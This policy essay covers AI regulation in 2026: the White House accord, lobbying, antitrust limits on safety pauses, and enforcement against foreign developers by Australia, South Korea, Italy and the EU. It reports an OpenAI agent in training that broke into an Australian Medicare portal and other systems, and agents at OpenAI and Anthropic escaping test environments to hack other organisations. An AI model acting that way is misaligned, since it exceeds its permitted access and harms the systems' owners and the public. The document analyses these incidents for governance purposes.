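Groups that otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called the process a "de facto licensing regime". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

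Officials have a good reason to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to answer them. That doesn't explain why they withheld the definition of a covered model or the list of trusted partners. A company on the list can repair its software before a new model becomes public, while its competitors have to wait.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question. She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian-led body in charge.

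### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all kinds of AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control.

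| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who train and release models | Monitor abilities and behaviour, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from entering outside systems |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
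| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find |

Board oversight could matter most where executives ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A committee that heard directly from staff might have acted sooner, if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

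The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the firms' "self-policing". A company must correct the faults auditors find, but the reported terms set no deadline and don't require it to hold back a model in the meantime. They also don't require it to show the audits to the public or a regulator.

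The accord lets each developer define the scope and scale of its own oversight, which Wheeler (2026) criticises in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*. One company could test for ten kinds of dangerous ability and another for three, and both could pass their audits. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, and in Gan's race model, audits without such a limit do not remove the incentive to race.

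Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making its terms law.

A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That places it close to the security agencies, where Trahan thinks the public would find it hardest to question. In December, Arnold and Amdur were still urging Congress to act decisively instead of leaving the work to the states (2026, *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*).

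### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that employ federal lobbyists report their spending to Congress every quarter. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, the last complete year, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. In 2024, OpenAI had spent roughly $1.8 million and Anthropic roughly $0.7 million. Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and children's safety, so it overstates what the company spent on AI policy.

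These reports leave out many kinds of influence, such as a donation to a think tank or an executive's personal phone call to the president. They list the bills a company lobbied on, but not the changes it asked for.

Election spending is larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state AI laws it considers burdensome and favours a single national framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

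Leading developers and their backers are paying for opposing campaigns, which makes it harder for them to capture Congress together. But a candidate without support from either side may struggle to be heard on AI, and both sides have a financial interest in the result.

### What the firms said about SB 1047

What several developers wanted from SB 1047, a California safety bill from 2024, is unusually clear because their letters became public. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The table compares the firms' general statements about regulation with what they sought from California.

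| Firm | Public position on AI safety or regulation | What it sought on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models | Opposed the bill and asked for federal rules instead |
| Anthropic | Supported rules against catastrophic risks | Asked for no new state agency and less enforcement before harm occurred, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
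| Google | Sundar Pichai wrote in 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate | Opposed the bill |
| Meta | Signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 | Opposed the bill, arguing that it would discourage open releases |
| xAI | Elon Musk had long warned that AI could be dangerous | Musk said California should probably pass the bill |

Legislators dropped the proposed agency from the bill and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurs, much as Anthropic had asked, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

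OpenAI's preference for federal rules did not directly contradict Altman's testimony, but Congress had passed no such rules, so defeating the state bill left no comparable law in force. The company has been fairly consistent since. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 blueprint in which OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", meaning a national framework based on recent and pending state laws. A better test of OpenAI's position will be whether it supports a specific federal bill that places real burdens on it.

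Anthropic's amendments would have made the law less burdensome for Anthropic, but the company then gave qualified support to a bill that would still have bound it, which is some evidence of sincerity. Musk's record suggests less sincerity, if TechRound is right that he helped stop the May 2026 order, which was voluntary and much milder than SB 1047. He may have honestly changed his mind, but his company also had far more at stake by then.

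### When safety cooperation becomes an antitrust problem

Firms could also write a common rule themselves, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, distinguishes cooperation on safety research, which is probably lawful, from agreements to delay products, which may not be.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply the per se rule to agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, which means they condemn these agreements without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing any benefits to competition against the harm.

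If two developers test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, customers still have two competing products, probably safer ones, so a court would most likely apply the rule of reason and allow the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in 2025, though only models they had already released. If they shared unreleased models, each might learn the other's launch date or product plans, which could help them avoid competing.

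Now suppose the same two firms agree not to release their next models for six months. Customers have to wait for both models, and a court may treat the agreement as an ordinary restriction of output, whatever the motive. Felstead applies this distinction to four pausing schemes that AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Scheme | How it works | Antitrust risk |
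|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides by itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails a danger test | Considerable, because courts may treat it as per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer separately promises one auditor to pause if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, but independent and objective tests would help the developers' defence |
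| Pausing required by law | The government orders the pause | None |

Even OpenAI's charter could raise antitrust problems. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and to start assisting that rival. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would presumably need the rival's consent, which could create an agreement between competitors.

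Felstead concludes that most research cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Fear of a lawsuit can still keep firms from cooperating, since winning takes years and a competitor or customer can sue even if the government approves. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that it wanted clearer guidance. But antitrust can also be a convenient excuse, so a firm that cites it should be able to name the joint project it gave up.

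### Felstead's remedies

Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research contracts. Firms that notify the government of a joint project also pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. Felstead reads the act as not protecting agreements to restrict output, so the amendment would have to add an exception for pauses. He would limit that exception to specific safety triggers and require the pauses to be temporary, public and open to review.

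Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about hacking threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance on the risks of frontier models. This would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a dangerous flaw, but it would not clearly protect the companies if they responded by agreeing to stop selling.

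Regulators could act faster than Congress. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines for cooperation between competitors, with a "safety zone" for groups that held no more than 20% of a market. The three leading developers would not have qualified, since even the two smallest of them, OpenAI and Google, together have 48% of business spending in Menlo Ventures' figures. Felstead therefore suggests new guidelines with a separate safe harbour for AI safety research.

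Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to, that it will, or that it won't say. A refusal could leave the firms more worried than before, which may be why none seems to have asked. Even an answer in their favour would not stop a private lawsuit.

### The proposal for shared capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that the limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

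OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

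Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. That method could make a model much better at hacking without improving how well it predicts ordinary text.

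Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047's original threshold would therefore have missed most of them, including some of the most capable models in the world. A limit based on computing power would be a poor substitute for perplexity, at least if nobody adjusted it for better training methods.

A shared limit could serve the public because it would bind the most capable developers first. If the leaders had to stop for three months to prove that their safeguards worked, the best open-weight developers could catch up. A firm that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to volunteer for such a pause. The proposal also resembles the common rules that work best in the race models.

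But established firms could benefit once several developers had reached the same limit. Customers would then choose by price, reputation and convenience, and a newcomer with a better method couldn't win them over with a more capable model. Proving that safeguards are adequate would also take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If the proof cost $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, and one with $100 million would spend half.

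It therefore matters who sets the limits and judges the safeguards. A private agreement between the leading firms would carry the same antitrust risk as Felstead's pausing agreement and let them decide when a newcomer was safe enough. A law could give that decision to a public body, have the tests published and pay for small developers to take them. The leading firms' reaction to such a law would be better evidence of their motives than the proposal itself, because the law would keep the safety benefits but remove their control over who may compete.

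## Safety law and foreign developers in smaller jurisdictions

A country that hosts no frontier developer can still pass an AI safety law, but the firms it most wants to regulate keep their staff, computers and most of their customers elsewhere. Each firm can comply, leave the country or ignore the law, and its choice depends heavily on how much money it makes there.

### Comply, withdraw or ignore

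Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $60 million in a country. If a safety law costs $20 million a year to follow, the developer will comply, because it still makes $40 million. If the law costs $80 million a year, the developer will leave the country, because staying would mean losing $20 million a year.

A developer saves money by ignoring the law if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of complying. A $50 million fine that the government has a 30% chance of collecting costs the developer $15 million on average, which is less than the $20 million cost of complying. The government could respond with a larger fine or an order to block the service, which would put at risk the whole $60 million the developer earns in the jurisdiction.

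A smaller jurisdiction could also make its law cheaper to follow by agreeing with other governments to accept the same assessment. If six countries accept one $80 million assessment, it costs the developer about $13 million per country, or about $18 million if each country adds $5 million of its own paperwork. A developer that makes $60 million in each country would then stay in all six, although it would have left any one of them if only that country had required the assessment.

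A real developer has already paid to train its model, so it would lose more than its 30% margin by leaving. It would also lose its customers to rivals, which makes a threat to leave less credible when three close competitors share the market than when one firm has it to itself. But a firm may refuse a rule it could easily afford because it expects other countries to copy the rule. If twenty countries each adopted their own $20 million version, the total cost would be $400 million.

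### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow one market's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because the European Union causes it so often. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, she gives five conditions. The market must be large, its officials must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be strict and apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or expensive for the company to make a separate version of its product for that market.

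Suppose a separate European model would cost a developer $300 million a year, while following the European rule worldwide would cost $200 million. If the developer makes $2 billion a year in Europe, it will stay and apply the rule worldwide because that is cheaper. Now suppose a country where it makes $60 million a year adopts the same rule alone. Both options cost more than the developer makes there, so it leaves. This is why small markets rarely cause a Brussels effect, however well they write their laws.

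Developers normally train one model for everyone, so they can't vary its training by country as easily as they can vary an age check or a label on generated pictures. Rules about training and testing are therefore more likely to spread to other countries than rules about what appears on the screen. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that at least parts of the EU's AI rules would spread this way.

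A smaller country can benefit from Europe's testing rules without passing any law, since a model that a developer has tested for Europe is often the same model it sells in Australia. But the country gets only the tests that Europe chose, and its own officials may never see the results. Even Europe's size doesn't guarantee that firms will accept its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

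### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed, then turned to a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

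No one in Australia had bought the agent. OpenAI said the breach happened while it was training an internal model without the safeguards it applies to public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), reported that the agent also accessed three other systems.

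The government learned of the breach 83 days later, on 10 September at the earliest. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

| What had to happen | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
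| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials find out | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI's first delay was partly excusable, because it found the breach while searching the records of billions of training and test runs. It then took four weeks to send a short email, which is harder to explain. The Australian government was at least partly to blame for the last nine days. Its staff were checking a reported software flaw and did not at first treat the message as news that an AI agent had broken into a government system.

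Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September. Five days later, OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). An Australian committee has little practical power to make a chief executive in California appear.

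Albanese described the direct effects as minor, but Australia still got a public apology, a senior witness and a good deal of technical information from OpenAI without using any legal power over it. Embarrassment was enough to make the company cooperate this time, probably because the breach was already public and it wanted to keep working with governments. A developer that cared less about its reputation might not have sent an email at all.

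### What Australia's review recommended

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the incident with the country's cyber security agencies and AI Safety Institute. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but its later cooperation constructive. It also criticises the government's procedures, which were suited to attacks by malicious hackers and did not help staff recognise a new kind of incident.

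The reviewers write that because market competition rewards firms for building more capable systems quickly, regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". This resembles the argument for common rules, except that one country of about 28 million people would set them.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, several of which are about getting information from developers. Recommendation 3 is to "consider" compulsory reporting of incidents, including misaligned behaviour and break-ins by AI agents, with deadlines. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for people and firms that report incidents or near misses. Australia already limits how officials can use some of the information that hacked companies volunteer, so that companies don't stay silent for fear of handing evidence to a regulator.

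A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay after the June Medicare breach. Australia already requires larger businesses to report a ransom payment to hackers within 72 hours. If the same limit had applied to OpenAI, it would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days before it did. But the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach, which took up to 54 days. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a monitoring duty, because otherwise developers could reduce what they have to report by monitoring their agents less.

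Recommendation 2 is that the government keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". If developers had staff and data centres in the country, a regulator would have something to inspect and, if necessary, seize. Australia has land and renewable energy to offer, though The Straits Times also reports a local backlash against AI over its environmental effects and proposed changes to copyright law. But the investment would also give a developer leverage over Australia, because it could threaten to move its jobs elsewhere. The proposed staff exchanges with developers carry a similar risk, because officials would learn how the systems work partly from people whose employer they may later have to punish.

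### What is law in Australia and what is only announced

Until the breach, Australia had no plan for a dedicated regulator. The Australian Government (2026) still treated existing laws as the basis for handling AI's risks when it responded to a Senate inquiry in March 2026. On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties on frontier AI companies operating in the country. He said the companies would have to report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security during development and use, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

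None of this is law yet. The government has only accepted a recommendation to consider the duty, and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the reporting proposal, which has no start date, is not yet law either.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Criminal offences for breaking into computers | Law |
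| A regulator for frontier developers, with penalties | Announced, with a bill planned for 2027 |
| Compulsory incident reports | Announced by the prime minister, though the review only recommends considering them |
| Independent evaluation and security controls | Announced, without published details |
| Published safety frameworks | Under consideration |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | Officials will explore options |

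The last measure could change the law most. To convict someone of hacking, prosecutors generally have to prove what a person knew or intended, but when an agent breaks into a website by itself, possibly nobody knew. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to stop people from arguing in their defence that they didn't know "the computer was loaded". Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would instead have to show that a company developed a model that did harm, and that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Giving an agent open internet access without monitoring it might be such a failure. In 2024, Australia introduced a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

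Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are almost too rich to fine. He has a point about fines, and convicting a company usually leads to another fine. But Australia would find it harder to prosecute executives than to pass a law allowing it, since most of them live in the United States and would have to be extradited.

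OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the June breach, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny. When asked whether the breach would have violated the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly. That question is worth settling before parliament votes, because a law that applied only to products on sale in Australia would miss a model that its developer was still training abroad, like the one that broke into the portal.

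### South Korea's local representatives

South Korea already has a law of the kind Australia is planning. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers foreign firms whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. Firms must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and must label some of its output. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and have a system for responding to accidents.

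A foreign firm without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it has total yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), Korean AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative gives the ministry the firm's safety documents and helps it carry out its duties. If the representative breaks these rules, the law treats the firm as having broken them.

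Requiring a local representative helps a regulator send legal orders to a company with no address in the country, but it doesn't solve much else. The representative may be a law firm that has no access to the developer's logs and holds none of its money. The largest administrative fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in that much about every 16 seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

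The safety duties are also narrow. They apply only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further conditions. This threshold, like the similar one in California's SB 1047, excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

So far the act is stronger evidence that foreign developers will accept a law that costs them little than that a smaller jurisdiction can impose one with high compliance costs. South Korea is also an unusually attractive market. OpenAI said in 2025 that the country had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other except the United States, and it opened a Seoul office that year. A firm with an office there doesn't need to appoint a representative, and it has more to lose than the fine in a dispute with the ministry.

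An earlier case under South Korea's privacy law shows what a local contact can achieve. When the privacy regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, the company appointed a local agent and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On the regulator's recommendation, it suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February, then restored them on 28 April after changing its privacy terms. People who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension.

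### Italy's orders against chatbots

Italy acted sooner than South Korea and used a less precise legal power. Its data protection authority, the Garante, can order a company to stop using Italians' personal data during an investigation. A chatbot can hardly work without processing what its users type, so such an order amounts to a ban.

On 30 March 2023, the Garante used this power against ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data, did not tell them enough about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. The Garante then set out what the company had to change, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

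OpenAI made some of the changes for Italy alone and others more widely. It asked Italian users to confirm their age, a check that is easy to limit to one country. It offered people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. The same privacy law applied throughout the EU, so OpenAI had little reason to handle these objections differently from one member state to another.

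The emergency order had changed the product within a month, but the authority had less success with its fine. In December 2024 it announced a penalty of €15 million, which OpenAI said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, after three years of proceedings.

OpenAI might have stayed out of Italy if it had considered only its Italian revenue. But two weeks after the order, other European authorities formed a joint task force on ChatGPT, so leaving Italy would not have protected the company from the same complaint in a much larger market. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a country of Italy's size could do outside the EU.

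DeepSeek responded quite differently in Italy than in South Korea. When the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked in January 2025 what data it collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but many people could still open the website. The company did later make binding commitments to Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false.

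| Case | Power used | Firm's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Emergency order on personal data | Left, then made changes | Back in four weeks |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Emergency order on personal data | Denied that the law applied | App gone from stores, website still reachable |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy inquiry and recommendation | Appointed an agent and paused downloads | Back in about ten weeks with new privacy terms |
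| AI Basic Act in South Korea, 2026 | Local representatives and safety duties | Little reason to resist so far | No fines in the first year |

These cases mostly concern privacy notices, consent and age checks, which cost little to fix. No smaller jurisdiction has yet made a leading developer retrain a model or delay its worldwide release for safety reasons. But Italy and South Korea showed that a regulator can get a developer to respond without a special AI law, as long as it has some power to interrupt the service.

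### What EU membership adds

The EU benefits a small country mainly by combining its market with those of the other members. Suppose a developer makes $4 of profit a year for each resident of the EU. It would make $5.6 million a year in Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, and $1.8 billion in the EU as a whole. An $80 million assessment would cost about fourteen times its annual profit in Estonia but only about 4% of its annual profit in the EU.

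The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

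Based on Pejic's revenue figures for the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI sells about $40 billion a year, so 3% would be $1.2 billion. For Anthropic, it would be about $2 billion. The actual limits are lower for now because the act uses the previous financial year's turnover and both firms have grown quickly. Even these lower limits are thousands of times South Korea's maximum fine.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

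Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover those tests at all, according to The Next Web, because it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The Commission could reply that the act calls on developers of the most powerful models to manage risks throughout a model's life, and that both companies already sell such models in Europe. If the lawyers are right, Europe has the gap that Australia needs to avoid. A developer would owe the public more care after releasing an agent than while training one with weaker safeguards.

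The EU also expects faster reporting than OpenAI managed in Australia. The act's code of practice, which both companies signed, gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. However, the code is voluntary, and the dispute over unreleased models also affects it.

Members give up some freedom in exchange. Only the Commission can enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models, so Estonia can ask it to act but can't order its own evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. Each member has a seat on the board that advises on the act, but large members have more specialists to send. The Commission also has to consider the EU's trade with the United States, which may make it more cautious than a small member wants.

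Privacy enforcement has moved in the same direction. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI had no European headquarters, so each national authority could act on its own. In February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users, and Ireland's regulator became the lead authority. Italy would now find it harder to block ChatGPT again, though it can still take urgent temporary measures. Most small member states probably gain more than they lose from this change, since few would have dared to act first.

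### Enforcing a law abroad

The Medicare case shows how much a foreign regulator depends on the developer for evidence. OpenAI had the agent's records, and Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email. An Australian investigator could examine the portal's logs, but could not learn from them what instructions the agent had received, whether anyone was monitoring it or how many similar attempts had failed.

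iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that Services Australia's existing data breach plans described the agency as having no legal authority to make other organisations share information about a breach affecting credentials it issues, such as Medicare numbers. The federal auditor has recommended giving it that power. This would help with companies in Australia, but a company abroad could still refuse, so a better rule would make access to logs a condition of selling in Australia.

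Fines are also hard to collect from a company with no local bank account, office or data centre, because foreign courts often refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from photographs on the internet, has taken advantage of this. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. When the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024, it noted that the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour. Australia's privacy regulator ordered the company to delete Australians' images in 2021 and gave up pursuing it three years later.

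Clearview had almost no customers in these countries, so it had little business to lose. The leading AI developers have more to lose because they want to sell to banks, hospitals and governments nearly everywhere. But a small developer of open-weight models could be as hard to regulate as Clearview. It can publish a model once, with no office or revenue in Australia, and Australians can then download copies from somebody else.

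A regulator also needs staff who can tell whether a developer's answers are true and which tests are missing from its results. Few small countries can hire many people who could otherwise work for the developers, which is one reason to test models jointly with other states. These staff also need to hear about incidents promptly. Australia had an AI Safety Institute in September 2026, but nobody told it about the breach for nine days.

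A developer can respond to a demand by threatening to leave, and the threat works partly because leaving would also hurt the country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied programmers on GitHub after ChatGPT left Italy in response to a ban. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also began using tools that disguise a user's location, which let many of them get around the ban. Businesses depend on AI much more today, so a similar withdrawal could be more disruptive now.

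Australia may hear such threats while it writes its new law. iTnews published *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* alongside a report of Google's warning that a separate internet safety bill could cut under-18s off from Gmail. Such a warning can be an honest description of what a badly drafted rule would require, or an attempt to frighten voters. To find out which, the government can ask the firm what each requirement would cost and check whether competitors give similar figures.

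Withdrawal would also do little to protect Australia from another breach like the one in June. The agent reached the Medicare portal over the internet from OpenAI's systems, and it could have done so even if ChatGPT had never gone on sale in Australia. To control that risk, Australia would have to influence how developers train and contain their models in other countries. On its own, it can at most make access to its market depend on those practices and secure its own websites in the meantime.

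## Competition law, digital taxes and trade retaliation

Competition law lets a government act against a foreign firm without passing a new law about AI. Most authorities can apply it when a firm's conduct harms local customers, even if the firm's headquarters and computers are abroad. Google, Microsoft and Meta have offices and large sales in most rich countries, so governments there can collect fines from them more easily than from a company like Clearview AI.

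### What an authority can reach

Merger law has done little about the investments that tie AI developers to cloud companies. Between September 2024 and March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. Anthropic sold too little in Britain for Amazon's deal to qualify, and Google and Microsoft had not gained enough control over the developers they invested in. A smaller country would meet the same obstacles, and could hardly undo a deal between two American firms even if it overcame them.

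Exclusive deals and default settings are easier to tackle because they affect local customers directly. In April 2025, Japan's Fair Trade Commission ordered Google to stop requiring phone makers to preinstall its search service and Chrome browser in return for its app store. The same reasoning could apply to a contract that made Gemini the only assistant on a phone.

Tying means making customers take one product to get another. Microsoft came close to this in Australia when it added its Copilot assistant to household Office subscriptions and raised prices by up to 45%. The competition and consumer regulator sued in October 2025, arguing that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds within two weeks. The regulator relied on consumer law, which was probably simpler than proving illegal tying.

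A firm can also refuse rivals access to a service they need. In January 2026, Meta barred other companies' AI chatbots from the system that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp, which left its own assistant without competitors there. In December, Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Meta exempted Italian users, then began charging rivals for each message. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the European Commission found in April that such fees had the same effect as the ban. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continued.

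### Single cases and rules set in advance

The WhatsApp order was quick for competition law. The Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping sites in 2010, fined it €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. The lead in AI could change many times in fourteen years. Temporary orders are faster, but an authority has to show that the harm is urgent.

Some governments therefore set rules in advance for designated firms. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a firm is a "gatekeeper" if it is very large and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of duties, even if no one has proved that it harmed competition.

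In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority must show that a firm has substantial and lasting power in a particular activity before it can give the firm "strategic market status" and write rules for it. Japan's law, fully in force since December 2025, covers only smartphone software and applies to Apple and Google.

| Power | How it has reached AI assistants | Largest fine for a first breach |
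|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Markets Act | Rival assistants will get access to Android features and Google search data | 10% of worldwide sales |
| Britain, strategic market status | Covers the AI answers in Google's search results, but the 2025 designation left out the Gemini assistant | 10% of worldwide sales |
| Japan, smartphone law | Indirectly, through rules on app stores and access to phone features | 20% of the relevant sales in Japan |

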